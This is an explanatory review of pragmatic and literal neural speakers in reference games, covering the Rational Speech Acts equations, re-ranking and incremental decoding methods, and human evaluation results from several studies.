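# Pragmatic and literal speakers in neural reference games

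## What is a reference game, and what makes a speaker literal or pragmatic?

A reference game is a task for two players, a speaker and a listener, who look at the same small set of objects. Only the speaker knows which object is the target, and must describe it so that the listener can pick it out from the others, called distractors. Psychologists and linguists use these games to study pragmatics, the side of language that depends on context and on what speakers and listeners expect of each other. Computer scientists use them to test neural networks that produce language, with a person or another network as the listener. The games suit both groups because they are easy to score by whether the listener picks the target.

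Researchers usually call a neural speaker literal if it describes the target from what it has learned about how people describe things, without simulating a listener. They call it pragmatic if it first simulates a listener, estimates how that listener would interpret each possible description, and chooses its words accordingly. Whether people understand pragmatic speakers more often depends a good deal on which literal speaker an experiment uses for comparison and on who is listening.

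### The rules and their origins

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, describe the smallest version of the game, in which both players see two images. Only the speaker is told which one is the target. The speaker writes a description, the listener uses it to choose an image, and both players win if the choice is right. Other versions have three or more candidates, or use patches of colour instead of pictured scenes, but the players always win or lose together, so neither gains by misleading the other.

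The reference game descends from the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis started from cases like Paul Revere's lantern code (one if by land, two if by sea) and modelled how making a sign and interpreting it fit together. A lantern means nothing until both sides settle on a code, but the players of a reference game already share a language. Their problem is choosing among the many true things the speaker could say, and the usual starting point for that problem is Grice (1975), *Logic and Conversation*. Grice argued that talk is normally cooperative and that speakers follow four kinds of maxims: Quality (say what is true and what you have evidence for), Quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), Relation (be relevant)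 and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of Quantity, since excess information might only waste time.

When there is a distractor, a description can satisfy Quality by being true but fail Quantity by not being informative enough. In an example from Andreas and Klein, "the owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the tree" both describe the target accurately, but only the target has a tree in it, so only the sentence about the tree gives a listener a good chance of winning. Truth depends only on the description and the target, but informativeness also depends on the distractors, so adding a distractor can make a true description uninformative.

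People handle this with little effort. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) paired players on the web and collected 53,365 messages about which of three colour patches was the target. Speakers gave the same patch different basic colour names when the distractors changed. In one display, two of the three patches were shades of blue, and the speaker still wrote only "blue" to mean the more typical one. The word was true of both patches, so it could work only because a listener would expect "teal" or "cyan" for the other.

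### The equations

Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a probabilistic theory of this kind of mutual expectation. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the basic model, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, lay it out in three layers. Write t for an object that might be the target and u for an utterance. The bottom layer is a literal listener, L0:

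L0(t | u) ∝ P(t) · Truth(u, t)

Truth(u, t) is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 otherwise. P(t) is the prior, the probability that the listener gives each object before hearing the utterance. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the values are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. With a flat prior, L0 splits the probability evenly among the objects that fit the utterance.

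The pragmatic speaker, S1, chooses utterances by their effect on L0:

S1(u | t) ∝ exp( α · ( log L0(t | u) − C(u) ) )

The term log L0(t | u) is high when the utterance makes the literal listener likely to pick the target, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best option. When α is near zero, S1 picks almost at random among the true words; as α grows, it nearly always picks the most useful one. When all costs are equal, S1 chooses each word with probability proportional to L0(t | u) raised to the power α. L0(t | u) is zero for a word that is false of the target, so S1 never uses it.

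The top layer is a pragmatic listener, L1, which works backwards from the speaker:

L1(t | u) ∝ P(t) · S1(u | t)

L1 assigns an object more probability the more likely S1 would have been to use that utterance for it. The recursion could continue with a speaker who anticipates L1, but the basic model stops here.

Scontras and colleagues find three of Grice's maxims in the speaker's rule. Quality corresponds to the truth requirement, Quantity to the preference for words that fit few objects, and Manner to the cost term. The rule has no separate term for Relation, but one is hardly necessary in a reference game because there is only one thing to talk about.

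### A worked example

In a simple reference game, the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can say one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". Each object is equally likely to be the target, and each word takes the same effort to say. "Green" and "circle" each fit only one object, so the literal listener, L0, always picks the right one. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so L0 has to guess between the two.

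A speaker that picks at random between the two words true of its target succeeds 75% of the time when the target is the blue circle. Half the time it says "circle", which always works, and otherwise it says "blue", which works half the time. The success rate is also 75% for the green square, but it is 50% for the blue square because both true words are ambiguous.

S1 does better on the blue circle. L0 picks the target with probability 1 after "circle" and one half after "blue", so with α at 1, S1 says "circle" twice as often as "blue", and success rises to 83%. With α at 4, S1 says "circle" 16 times as often as "blue", and success reaches 97%.

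| Target | Random true word | S1, α = 1 | S1, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Blue circle | 75% | 83% | 97% |
| Green square | 75% | 83% | 97% |
| Average | 67% | 72% | 81% |

Assigning costs to words can undo the gain. Suppose "circle" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69) and the other words have none. This exactly cancels the advantage of "circle", so S1 uses "blue" and "circle" equally often for the blue circle, and success on that object drops back to 75%. A speaker that takes cost into account can therefore be understood less often than one that ignores it, even though both reason about the same listener.

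No value of α helps with the blue square, because S1 can only choose between two words and neither singles it out. Even a speaker that always picks the best word averages at most 83% with L0 as the listener. Getting past that limit requires a different listener. When L1 hears "blue", it compares how often S1 would use that word for each blue object, which is half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the blue circle. L1 favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

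At α = 1, reasoning about the speaker improves the listener's accuracy very little overall. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% for the blue square but falls from 83% to 80% for the blue circle, because S1 still calls the circle "blue" a third of the time and L1 now takes "blue" to mean the square more often than the circle. The average rises from 72% to 73%. At α = 4, if L1 expects a speaker with that α, the average rises from 81% to 93%. Reasoning about the speaker therefore helps more when the speaker is reliable and the listener knows it. Scontras and colleagues point out that the prior matters too, since a listener who expects the blue circle strongly enough will choose it on hearing "blue", even with pragmatic inference. At α = 1, this happens once the listener thinks the circle is more than one and a half times as likely to be the target as the blue square.

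### How well the theory fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on displays like this one. One group of 206 participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 263 saw a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. To measure the prior, a third group bet on the object after hearing that the speaker had used a word the participants did not know. Frank and Goodman (2012, *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*) fixed α at 1, gave every word the same cost and used seven types of display, which differed in the features the objects shared. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation was 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100, which were trivial because the word either did not fit the object or fitted only that object.

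That is a close fit, but only to how participants divided bets among a few given options, and the average of many people's bets can follow the equations even when few individuals' bets do. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, concede that these tasks were extremely restricted as a way to study how people speak. When helpful speakers choose their own words, they often say more than the model requires. Asked to point out a face with glasses next to a face with glasses and a hat, they will say "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they are unsure that the listener will infer "no hat" from "glasses" alone.

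The same review reports mixed evidence about how deeply listeners reason. In several experiments, participants performed at chance when a game required more steps than L1 takes, and a later study found signs of deeper reasoning in only about 15% of participants. It is therefore doubtful that extra layers of recursion would help a system that talks to the general public. Whether people take even the first step when the speaker is a machine is a separate question.

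### From truth tables to learned meanings

The example above needs a list of four words and a table of which word fits which object, both written by hand. Nobody can write such a table for photographs and free English sentences. Monroe and colleagues identify two obstacles, the truth function and the set of possible utterances. To make S1's probabilities add up to 1, we must divide by a sum over everything the speaker might have said, which has infinitely many terms if sentences can be any length.

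Andreas and Klein (2016) describe two earlier ways around this. Some researchers trained models directly on records of people playing reference games, which are scarce. Others kept the simulated listener but restricted the speaker to a small domain with a hand-written grammar. Andreas and Klein combined the strengths of both approaches. They trained a neural listener and a neural speaker on captions written by people who had seen a single scene and no distractor. The listener learned meanings by matching each caption to its scene rather than to another scene drawn at random. The speaker generated candidate sentences, which the system re-ranked using the listener's scores.

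In place of Truth(u, t), a learned listener has a score for how well a description and an image match. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, give a compact version. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the words, and D(t, u) measures how closely the two lists agree. The literal listener is then

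L0(t | u) = exp( D(t, u) ) / Σ exp( D(t′, u) )

where the sum runs over all the objects t′ on display. The equations for S1 and L1 can stay as they were. For the endless set of utterances, Monroe and colleagues substitute a sample. They draw eight descriptions for each colour patch from a trained speaker and treat these, together with the message actually sent, as everything that could have been said.

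The change adds a risk that the hand-written models do not have, because a learned listener can be wrong about words. In the example with squares and circles, L0 interprets "blue" correctly because the table defines its meaning. Monroe and colleagues show a case with an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown. The human speaker wrote "blue" for the ordinary blue, but the neural L0 gave the cyan a probability of 91%. A speaker model that uses this listener to score its words will mark down "blue" for the ordinary blue, although most people would have understood it. In hand-written RSA, a speaker whose words lead L0 to the right object has, within the model, communicated well. When L0 is a trained network, whether the speaker has communicated well needs to be checked with people.

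### Three speakers under two names

Papers that report a gain for pragmatic speakers need something to compare them with, and the word "literal" covers two quite different baselines.

A context-blind speaker receives only the target, so it acts as an image captioner and describes an owl the same way whatever the other image shows. A literal speaker that sees the distractors as well as the target produces a description in one pass, without using an internal listener. It is usually trained on examples from people playing the game. A pragmatic speaker has an internal listener and chooses its words based on how that listener is likely to interpret them.

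Papers do not use these labels consistently with these distinctions. Andreas and Klein's "literal speaker", S0, is context-blind because it receives only the target. Monroe and colleagues' S0 reads all three colours, with the target last, before it produces a word. *ShapeGlot* (2019), a study of how language distinguishes everyday objects of similar shape, is unusually helpful because it includes all three speakers.

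The distinction matters because a pragmatic speaker differs from a context-blind one in two ways. It simulates a listener, and it gets information about the distractors through that listener. If it does better, either difference could be the reason. In the example with squares and circles, a speaker with the fixed rule "name a feature that no other object has, if there is one" always says "circle" for the blue circle and "green" for the green square. It reaches 83% with L0, better than S1 at α = 4, by looking at the distractors without simulating a listener. To isolate the effect of simulating a listener, an experiment has to compare the pragmatic speaker with a literal speaker that sees the same display and, ideally, has the same training data.

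In Monroe and colleagues' corpus of colour games, human players wrote 1.7 words on average when all the colours were far apart, 2.7 when one distractor was close to the target and 3.3 when all three colours were close together. The literal speaker, S0, averaged 2.0, 2.8 and 3.7 words in the same conditions, because training on people who were adapting to context had taught it to adapt as well. The pragmatic speaker's averages were identical to S0's, and it used comparatives ("darker"), superlatives and negations about as often. Two speakers whose messages are similar in form can still differ in how often a listener finds the target, but these figures make it risky to attribute every sign of sensitivity to context to the simulated listener.

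### What the experiments measure

Referential success is the share of games in which the listener picks the target. To interpret it, we need to compare it with both chance and human performance. Chance is 50% with two candidates and 33% with three, so a score of 70% is further above chance with three. Monroe and colleagues report that in the colour games, human listeners understood human speakers in 97% of rounds when the colours were far apart and 83% when they were close, so it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to get near 100% when the colours are close.

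The evaluating listener can be a network or a person. Networks are cheap to run and can play thousands of games overnight. But the evaluating network must at least be separate from the speaker's internal listener, or the speaker will be tested with the same listener it used to choose its descriptions. *ShapeGlot* keeps the two separate. Even then, success shows only that another network understood the description, so claims about human understanding require human listeners.

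A speaker can get a listener to pick the right image with an odd string of words, so some studies collect fluency ratings as well as success rates. Andreas and Klein showed raters single sentences without the images and asked them to judge the linguistic quality from 1 to 5. Because the raters never saw the target, a false sentence could still score a 5. Fluency ratings are therefore useful mainly alongside a success rate.

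Message length, in words or characters, is a proxy for the speaker's effort, but it also reflects what the speaker assumes about the listener. In simulated games by Naszádi and colleagues, with four distractors and messages of one or two words, a speaker that expected a literal listener used 1.24 words on average, and a speaker that expected the listener to reason about the speaker used 1.09. The shorter message is an improvement only if the real listener reasons as the speaker expected.

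The last measure is the time a person takes to find the target after receiving the description. Two descriptions can have the same success rate even if one of them makes the listener inspect every object on the screen. A longer description can also lead to a faster search. When a table has only one mug, "the red mug" may be one word too long, but if the table is crowded, the colour helps the listener find the mug faster. Judged by word count alone, the extra word would be considered waste. Grice's doubt about forbidding extra information applies here, and it is a reason to be careful with studies that treat the shortest successful description as the best one.

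## Do people identify the target more often when the speaker picks its sentence with a simulated listener?

Yes, people identified the target more often in three studies, by 3 to 26 percentage points. In each study, a literal speaker proposes several complete sentences, a simulated listener scores each one, and the system sends the sentence with the best score. The gain depends heavily on whether the literal speaker could already see the distractors.

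### Sampling and re-ranking

Andreas and Klein built their pragmatic speaker from two networks, the context-blind speaker S0 and the literal listener L0. In each game the system takes four steps:

1. S0 receives the target and generates a number of sentences at random, with likelier sentences coming up more often.
2. L0 receives each sentence along with both images and estimates the probability that the sentence refers to the target.
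3. The system combines L0's probability with the probability that S0 gives the sentence.
4. It sends the sentence with the highest combined score.

The combined score for a sentence u and a target t is

score(u) = w · log P_L(t | u) + (1 − w) · log P_S(u | t)

where P_L is the listener's probability, P_S is the speaker's, and w is the listener weight. At w = 0 the system keeps whichever candidate S0 considers most probable, and at w = 1 only the listener's opinion counts. (Andreas and Klein put the weight on the speaker instead, so their published setting of 0.02 is a w of 0.98.) The formula is close to the RSA rule for S1, except that effort no longer determines the cost of an utterance. A sentence is now costly if S0 would rarely produce it.

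The system has to sample sentences and try them one at a time because L0 can only score a finished sentence. L0's score does not break down into separate scores for each word, so the system has no quicker way to find the best sentence. S0 is a convenient source of sentences worth trying. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2017), in *Comprehension-guided referring expressions*, used the same approach to describe one object within an image and called it generate-and-rerank.

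The speaker's score guards against the listener's mistakes. Without it, a search for the highest-scoring sentence could select a string of words that produces the right response from L0 but that no person would write.

### An example with three sentences

In the owl example from the previous section, the target shows an owl in a tree, both owls wear hats, and the distractor has no tree. The table below lists three candidate sentences from S0, with probabilities invented for illustration. The last four columns give the combined score at different values of w, with the highest score for each value in bold.

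| Candidate | P_S | P_L | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.98 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the owl is wearing a hat" | 0.10 | 0.50 | **−2.30** | **−1.50** | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| "the owl is sitting in the tree" | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.91 | −2.01 | **−0.18** | −0.11 |
| "tree owl tree" | 0.00001 | 0.99 | −11.51 | −5.76 | −0.24 | **−0.01** |

With equal weights, the system still chooses the sentence about the hat, which doesn't help the listener identify the target. It chooses the sentence about the tree once w passes 0.73, and the ungrammatical string only when w is above 0.988.

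The useful values of w are close to 1 because the two scores vary on very different scales. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm can differ by several units between candidates. The logarithm of the listener's probability changes by only 0.69 when that probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The speaker's score therefore still has considerable influence at w = 0.98, and in the table it is enough to reject "tree owl tree".

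The number of samples also matters. A sentence with a probability of 0.02 has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and an 87% chance in 100. "Tree owl tree" has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 100 samples. Sampling from S0 therefore filters out most nonsense before scoring, even at w = 1. But if the sample is too small, it may contain no informative sentence for the listener to choose.

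### Clip-art scenes

Andreas and Klein tested the method on the Abstract Scenes Dataset, which contains 10,020 clip-art pictures with up to six captions each. Many show two characters called Mike and Jenny with things like baseball bats, hamburgers and snakes. The networks received a list of the objects and actions in each scene, so they did not have to recognise them from pixels. Andreas and Klein used scenes kept out of training to make 200 test pairs that differed in up to four objects and 200 hard pairs that differed in exactly one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw both scenes and one sentence and chose the scene that matched.

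The workers found the target 81% of the time with the pragmatic speaker's sentences and 64% with S0's. On the hard pairs, they found it 68% and 53% of the time, so S0 was barely better than chance. Andreas and Klein also reimplemented an earlier captioner, trained contrastively on targets that were each paired with a random distractor. With its sentences, workers found the target 69% of the time on all pairs and 58% on hard ones. The pragmatic speaker's advantage over both baselines was statistically significant.

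The descriptions change with the distractor. For one scene, the system wrote "mike is holding a baseball bat" when the distractor had no bat, but described a snake slithering away when the same scene had a different distractor. The networks had learned only from captions of single scenes, so the choice between the bat and the snake came from L0's scores.

On the development set, which Andreas and Klein used for tuning, the pragmatic speaker outperformed S0 by 14 to 20 points at every level of difficulty. S0's success rate rose from 50% on pairs with one differing object to 78% on pairs with four, while the pragmatic speaker's rose from 64% to 94%. The pragmatic speaker still failed on more than a third of the pairs with one difference. One likely reason is that L0 can only choose among sentences S0 generates, and S0 generates them without access to the distractor, so they may not mention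 the one object that differs.

The effect of sample size fits this explanation. With one sample, the speaker has nothing to choose between, and success on the development set was 66%, the same as for S0. Success rose to 75% with ten samples and 83% with 100. It rose only to 85% with 1,000, and Andreas and Klein settled on 100.

### How much fluency does it cost?

The most informative sentence could be a clumsy one. To measure this, Andreas and Klein drew ten sentences from S0 for each of 100 development pairs, then had people rate all 1,000 for fluency and play the game with them. They could then work out which sentence the system would have sent at any value of w, and how people had responded to it.

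Success was highest at w = 1, but the sentences were less fluent. Giving the speaker's score a very small weight made them almost perfectly fluent again, with little loss of success. At w = 0.98, the average fluency rating was 4.8 out of 5, the same as for S0 alone. In one game, the system chose "a hamburger on the ground" at w = 1, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.9 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.8. The caption was already generic at 0.8, as expected from the difference in scales.

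Su, Wu and colleagues (2017) dropped the speaker's score altogether in *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games*. Their neural speakers wrote short phrases to tell two pictures of aircraft apart. On a validation set judged by people, they found that the best weight for the speaker's score was close to zero, so they set w to 1. Their system chose from only ten phrases, all among the most probable the speaker could produce, so the candidates were presumably already fluent enough.

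Both teams used human judgements to set the weight w, which seems to matter. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) instead set w to maximise the success of a neural evaluating listener. With w set this way, two older methods produced captions so disfluent that they misled people. Those methods apply the weight while building the caption, so they lack the safeguard of choosing among sentences that a literal speaker has already completed. When a system re-ranks whole sentences, fluency and informativeness conflict only mildly. The conflict would probably grow with a very large sample and w at 1, because rare and strange candidates would be more likely to turn up.

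### Similar chairs

S0 in the clip-art experiment never saw the distractor. *ShapeGlot* sets a harder standard, because its main baseline is a literal speaker that does.

The objects are chairs, shown three at a time as computer renderings without colour or texture, so they differ only in shape. In half of the original displays, the three chairs are very similar. *ShapeGlot* paired Mechanical Turk workers to play the game through a chat box and collected 78,789 utterances about 4,511 chairs. The human listeners chose correctly in 94.2% of the games with similar chairs and 97.2% of the easier ones.

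The literal speaker learned from these games. It receives all three chairs, with the target last, and writes a description in one pass. The pragmatic speaker samples 50 utterances from the literal speaker for each display and re-ranks them with an internal listener. The ranking formula also includes the literal speaker's score, adjusted for length because longer utterances are less probable. For the human test, however, the team set the weight w to 1, which removed the speaker's score from the ranking. The team made one version of each speaker that worked from images of the chairs and another that worked from point clouds, which are sets of points in space that trace an object's surface.

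For the test, each speaker described the target in 1,200 displays with chairs that had not been targets in training. An average of about 2.2 people responded to each description. They always saw ordinary renderings, even when the speaker had worked from point clouds. Random guessing would identify the target 33% of the time.

| Speaker | Input | Success with neural listener | Success with people |
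|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | Images | 64.0% | not tested |
| Context-blind | Point clouds | 59.1% | not tested |
| Literal, sees distractors | Images | 76.6% | 68.3% |
| Literal, sees distractors | Point clouds | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| Pragmatic | Images | 92.2% | 78.7% |
| Pragmatic | Point clouds | 90.3% | 69.4% |

These are the figures in the final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2019.

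With images, the simulated listener raised people's success rate at identifying the target by 10.4 percentage points and cut failures by a third. With point clouds, the gain was only 3.2 points. If each speaker received about 2,600 responses, the standard error of these differences is roughly 1.3 points, or somewhat more if responses to the same description tend to agree. The gain with images is therefore much larger than chance would produce, but the gain with point clouds is less certain.

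The neural evaluating listener's scores do not show this contrast. Re-ranking raised the point-cloud speaker's score by 18.8 points and the image speaker's by 15.6, so the point-cloud speaker, which helped people least, appeared to improve the most. The two neural listeners were trained on separate halves of the data but had similar architectures, which is one reason their agreement is weak evidence about people.

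The point-cloud speaker may have gained so little because its internal listener was weaker. Re-ranking uses the listener to choose the sentence, so the listener's errors affect the choice. In *ShapeGlot*'s tests on descriptions written by people, a listener that used only point clouds picked the right chair 65.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for one that used images.

The pragmatic speakers succeeded with descriptions not much longer than the literal speakers', averaging 4.97 words against 4.21. They also used a wider vocabulary, with 14% more distinct nouns and 33% more distinct adjectives after adjusting for length. Human speakers averaged 6.1 words for the easy displays and 8.4 for the hard ones, and their listeners did far better than the 78.7% that the best neural speaker achieved. Part of that difference may come from the chat box, which let those listeners ask questions when a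 description was unclear.

The team also tested the image-based pragmatic speaker on 300 photographs of chairs from furniture catalogues, each paired with two randomly chosen distractors. People picked the right chair 70.1% of the time, which is a good result for a network trained on grey renderings. But without a literal speaker's result on the same photographs, we can't tell how much the internal listener contributed.

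### How much of the gain comes from simulating a listener?

One of Andreas and Klein's own comparisons helps show how much of their pragmatic speaker's 17-point gain over S0 came simply from information about the distractor. They built a speaker by hand that had no internal listener and received only the objects present in the target and absent from the distractor. It reached 78% on the development pairs and 69% on the hard ones, compared with 66% and 54% for S0 and 83% and 73% for the pragmatic speaker.

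A speaker given the differences between the scenes achieved 12 of the 17 points gained on ordinary pairs and 15 of the 19 on hard ones. The remaining 4 or 5 points are close to the margin of error for sets of 200 pairs. On this evidence, most of the clip-art gain came from information about the distractor. The hand-built speaker needs a list of the objects in each scene, which photographs do not come with, and Andreas and Klein found no easy substitute. They trained a speaker to imitate the pragmatic one, with both scenes as input, but it did not do significantly better than S0.

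*ShapeGlot* gives a cleaner estimate because both of its speakers see the distractors and learn from the same games. The literal speaker had also already benefited from a listener, since the team saved the version from training whose utterances a neural listener understood best. The 10.4 points are therefore a gain over a fairly strong baseline. But re-ranking also gives the pragmatic speaker 50 attempts at a description, and picking the best of many attempts might help by itself if the speaker's output is uneven.

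The aircraft experiment by Su and colleagues addresses both problems. They used two speakers, one that saw only the target and one that saw both pictures. Each speaker produced ten phrases for each of 100 pairs of aircraft. The literal condition used the phrase that the speaker ranked first, and the pragmatic condition used the one that an internal listener ranked first. Both conditions therefore had the same number of candidates and differed only in how the phrase was chosen. Three people judged each phrase and could answer "not sure". A phrase counted as successful if at least two picked the target.

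| Speaker | Phrase ranked first by the speaker | Phrase ranked first by the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 68% | 94% |
| Sees both pictures | 82% | 95% |

Without a simulated listener, seeing the distractor raised people's accuracy by 14 points. Simulating a listener raised it by 26 points for the context-blind speaker and by 13 for the speaker that saw both pictures. That 13-point gain cannot come from extra attempts or from access to the distractor. Most of it came from pairs where the speaker's phrase had left people undecided. The number of pairs on which no two people agreed on an aircraft fell from 13 to 3, while the number on which most people chose the wrong one fell from 5 to 2. If people had guessed whenever they were undecided, the gain would have been 8 points.

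After re-ranking, the two speakers' results differed by one pair of aircraft. A context-blind speaker can evidently do very well if its ten phrases include a good one and the listener recognises it. That is fairly likely in the aircraft game, because the pairs are random and the phrases are short and usually name one feature, such as the shape of the nose. It is less likely with three nearly identical chairs. In *ShapeGlot*, re-ranking also made the context-blind speaker's utterances highly informative to a neural listener, but the study didn't test them with human listeners.

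*Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), a thesis on describing objects within photographs, also controls for the number of attempts. Its re-ranking speaker and a baseline without a listener each chose one expression from 100 samples. A neural comprehension model identified the target more accurately from the re-ranking speaker's expressions, which also overlapped more with human wording on measures such as BLEU. The accuracy result is partly circular because a comprehension model also chose those expressions, but the overlap measures do not use such a model. The human test in the thesis compared re-ranking with other trained speakers but not with the 100-sample baseline, so the aircraft experiment remains the better evidence about people.

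Su and colleagues also found that the internal listener that was more accurate on people's phrases was less effective at choosing phrases for the speaker. They trained one listener on the pairs that annotators had compared and another on targets with random distractors. The first was slightly more accurate on phrases written by people, at 86.3% against 84.2%. But when the listeners re-ranked the context-blind speaker's phrases, people identified the target 87% of the time with the first listener and 94% with the second. Su and colleagues suspect that the first listener was overfitted to the way people write, which made it less accurate at scoring phrases generated by a network.

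## What changes when the listener is consulted at every word?

A speaker that consults its internal listener at every word can find distinctive sentences that it would hardly ever produce by sampling. In two studies, human listeners found the target 2 to 22 percentage points more often with such speakers than with a context-blind one. The search can also produce strings that no person would write, a risk that depends largely on whether the listener is a separate model or comes from the speaker's own probabilities.

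### When no sampled sentence is distinctive

Re-ranking can only pick the best of the sentences that the literal speaker proposes. Suppose a distinctive description needs three unusual words in a row, and the speaker would choose each with probability 0.1. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.001 and only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples. Using the listener to score each word during generation makes the phrase easier to produce, because the scores only have to promote one unusual word at a time.

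Captioners that learn from single images often have this problem. In *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) collected 1,000 pairs of similar photographs from COCO, a large set of captioned everyday scenes. They chose the pairs whose machine-written captions shared the most words. In 539 of the pairs, the two captions were identical.

The same team found that a better listener hardly helps when the samples are poor. Their system had to describe a bird so as to distinguish its species from a similar one, and they measured how closely the output matched descriptions people had written for the same purpose. Picking from ten samples at random scored 13.4, and letting a trained listener pick alone scored 14.7. Drawing more samples helped far more. When the speaker's score also counted, re-ranking scored about 16 with ten samples and 18.8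 with 100. A word-by-word search that kept only ten partial sentences at a time scored 18.5.

### Three ways to score the next word

Andreas and Klein had to wait for complete sentences because their listener's score did not break down by word. Vedantam and colleagues got round this by building the listener out of the captioner itself. Their listener's score is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the captioner finds a sentence given the target t, divided by how probable it finds the same sentence given the distractor d. With this score in the re-ranking formula, the terms combine into

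score(u) = log P_S(u | t) − w · log P_S(u | d)

Both terms are sums over the words of the sentence, so this score can be worked out word by word. If h is the caption so far, the score of a next word x is

score(x) = log P_S(x | t, h) − w · log P_S(x | d, h)

The first term, the emitter, favours words that suit the target. The second, the suppressor, penalises words that suit the distractor. The system runs a beam search, which keeps the best few partial sentences, extends each by one word, and again keeps the best few. (Vedantam and colleagues put the weight on the speaker, so their setting of 0.3 for photographs is a w of 0.7.)

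Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, also took the listener from the captioner, but kept closer to RSA. Their incremental RSA uses Bayes' rule to turn the captioner's probabilities into a belief about which image is the target:

P_L(t | x, h) ∝ P(t | h) · P_S(x | t, h)

S1(x | t, h) ∝ P_S(x | t, h) · P_L(t | x, h)^α

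Here P(t | h) is the probability the listener assigns to t given the caption so far. The captioner writes one character at a time, so x is a letter or a space, and the system compares about 30 options at each step instead of about 20,000 words. The exponent α corresponds to a listener weight of w = α / (1 + α), so the published setting of α = 5 gives w = 5/6.

PICL, the method of Fried and colleagues, brings in a second model. The listener is CLIP, a network trained separately to measure how well a text matches an image. CLIP compares the partial caption with every image on display, and its similarity scores give the listener's probabilities. The speaker then ranks the possible continuations by

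P_L(t | h, x)^w · P_S(x | t, h)^(1 − w)

This is the re-ranking formula from the previous section, applied to unfinished captions. The speaker is a strong context-blind captioner called OFA.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the target is a photograph of a red double-decker bus and the distractor shows a white one. The caption so far is "a", and the table compares three possible next words, using invented probabilities. "Sidecar" stands for a word that fits neither photograph but that the captioner happens to rate 100 times as likely for the target as for the distractor. CLIP gives the target a probability of 0.50 after "a double", 0.85 after "a red" and 0.55 after "a sidecar". The last six columns give the logarithmic scores, with the winner in bold.

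| Next word | P_S, target | P_S, distractor | Emitter-suppressor, w = 5/6 | Emitter-suppressor, w = 1 | Incremental RSA, w = 5/6 | Incremental RSA, w = 1 | PICL, w = 5/6 | PICL, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "double" | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.69 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| "red" | 0.10 | 0.004 | **2.30** | 3.22 | **−0.42** | −0.04 | **−0.52** | **−0.16** |
| "sidecar" | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 1.92 | **4.61** | −1.93 | **−0.01** | −2.42 | −0.60 |

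At w = 0, every method would write "double", leading to "a double decker bus", which fits both photographs. At w = 5/6, all three prefer "red". At w = 1, the two methods that derive the listener from the captioner switch to "sidecar", while PICL keeps "red" because CLIP does not share the quirk in the captioner that favors "sidecar".

The emitter-suppressor score fails first as w rises, preferring "sidecar" once w passes 0.87, while incremental RSA does so only above 0.99. The emitter-suppressor score uses the odds in favour of the target, which have no upper limit, so a ratio of 100 scores higher than a ratio of 25. Incremental RSA uses the listener's probability, which is already 0.96 for "red" and can't rise above 1.

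That protection weakens when there are more images. With α at 5 and two equally likely images, a word that identifies the image can gain at most a factor of 32 (2 to the power 5) over a word that fits both equally well. With ten images, the factor can reach 100,000. "Double" is 40,000 times as probable as "sidecar", so if no ordinary word distinguished the ten images, the speaker could choose "sidecar".

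Incremental RSA also carries the listener's belief forward from one step to the next. Once "red" has raised the probability of the target to 0.96, the speaker has little reason to choose a distinctive next word and can continue with "double decker bus". But in Cohn-Gordon and colleagues' tests, resetting the belief at each step lowered success only from 68.0% to 67.4%.

### How well do speakers with a derived listener perform?

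Vedantam and colleagues tested emitter-suppressor decoding with people. Raters saw two COCO photographs and one caption and chose the photograph that the caption was more likely to describe. On pairs matched only for visual similarity by a vision network, the share of correct choices rose from 74.6% with the context-blind captioner to 89.0% with emitter-suppressor decoding. On pairs with overlapping captions, it rose from 52.5% to 74.1%. The context-blind captioner was close to chance on those pairs because, by its own scores, more than half of its captions fitted both photographs equally well.

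Incremental RSA also did well in its original tests, though only a neural listener judged the captions. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues built two sets of 100 groups of ten similar images and made each image the target in turn. They trained a second captioner on separate data and used Bayes' rule to turn it into the listener. Incremental RSA raised the listener's success rate from 48.9% to 68.0% on one set and from 47.5% to 65.9% on the other.

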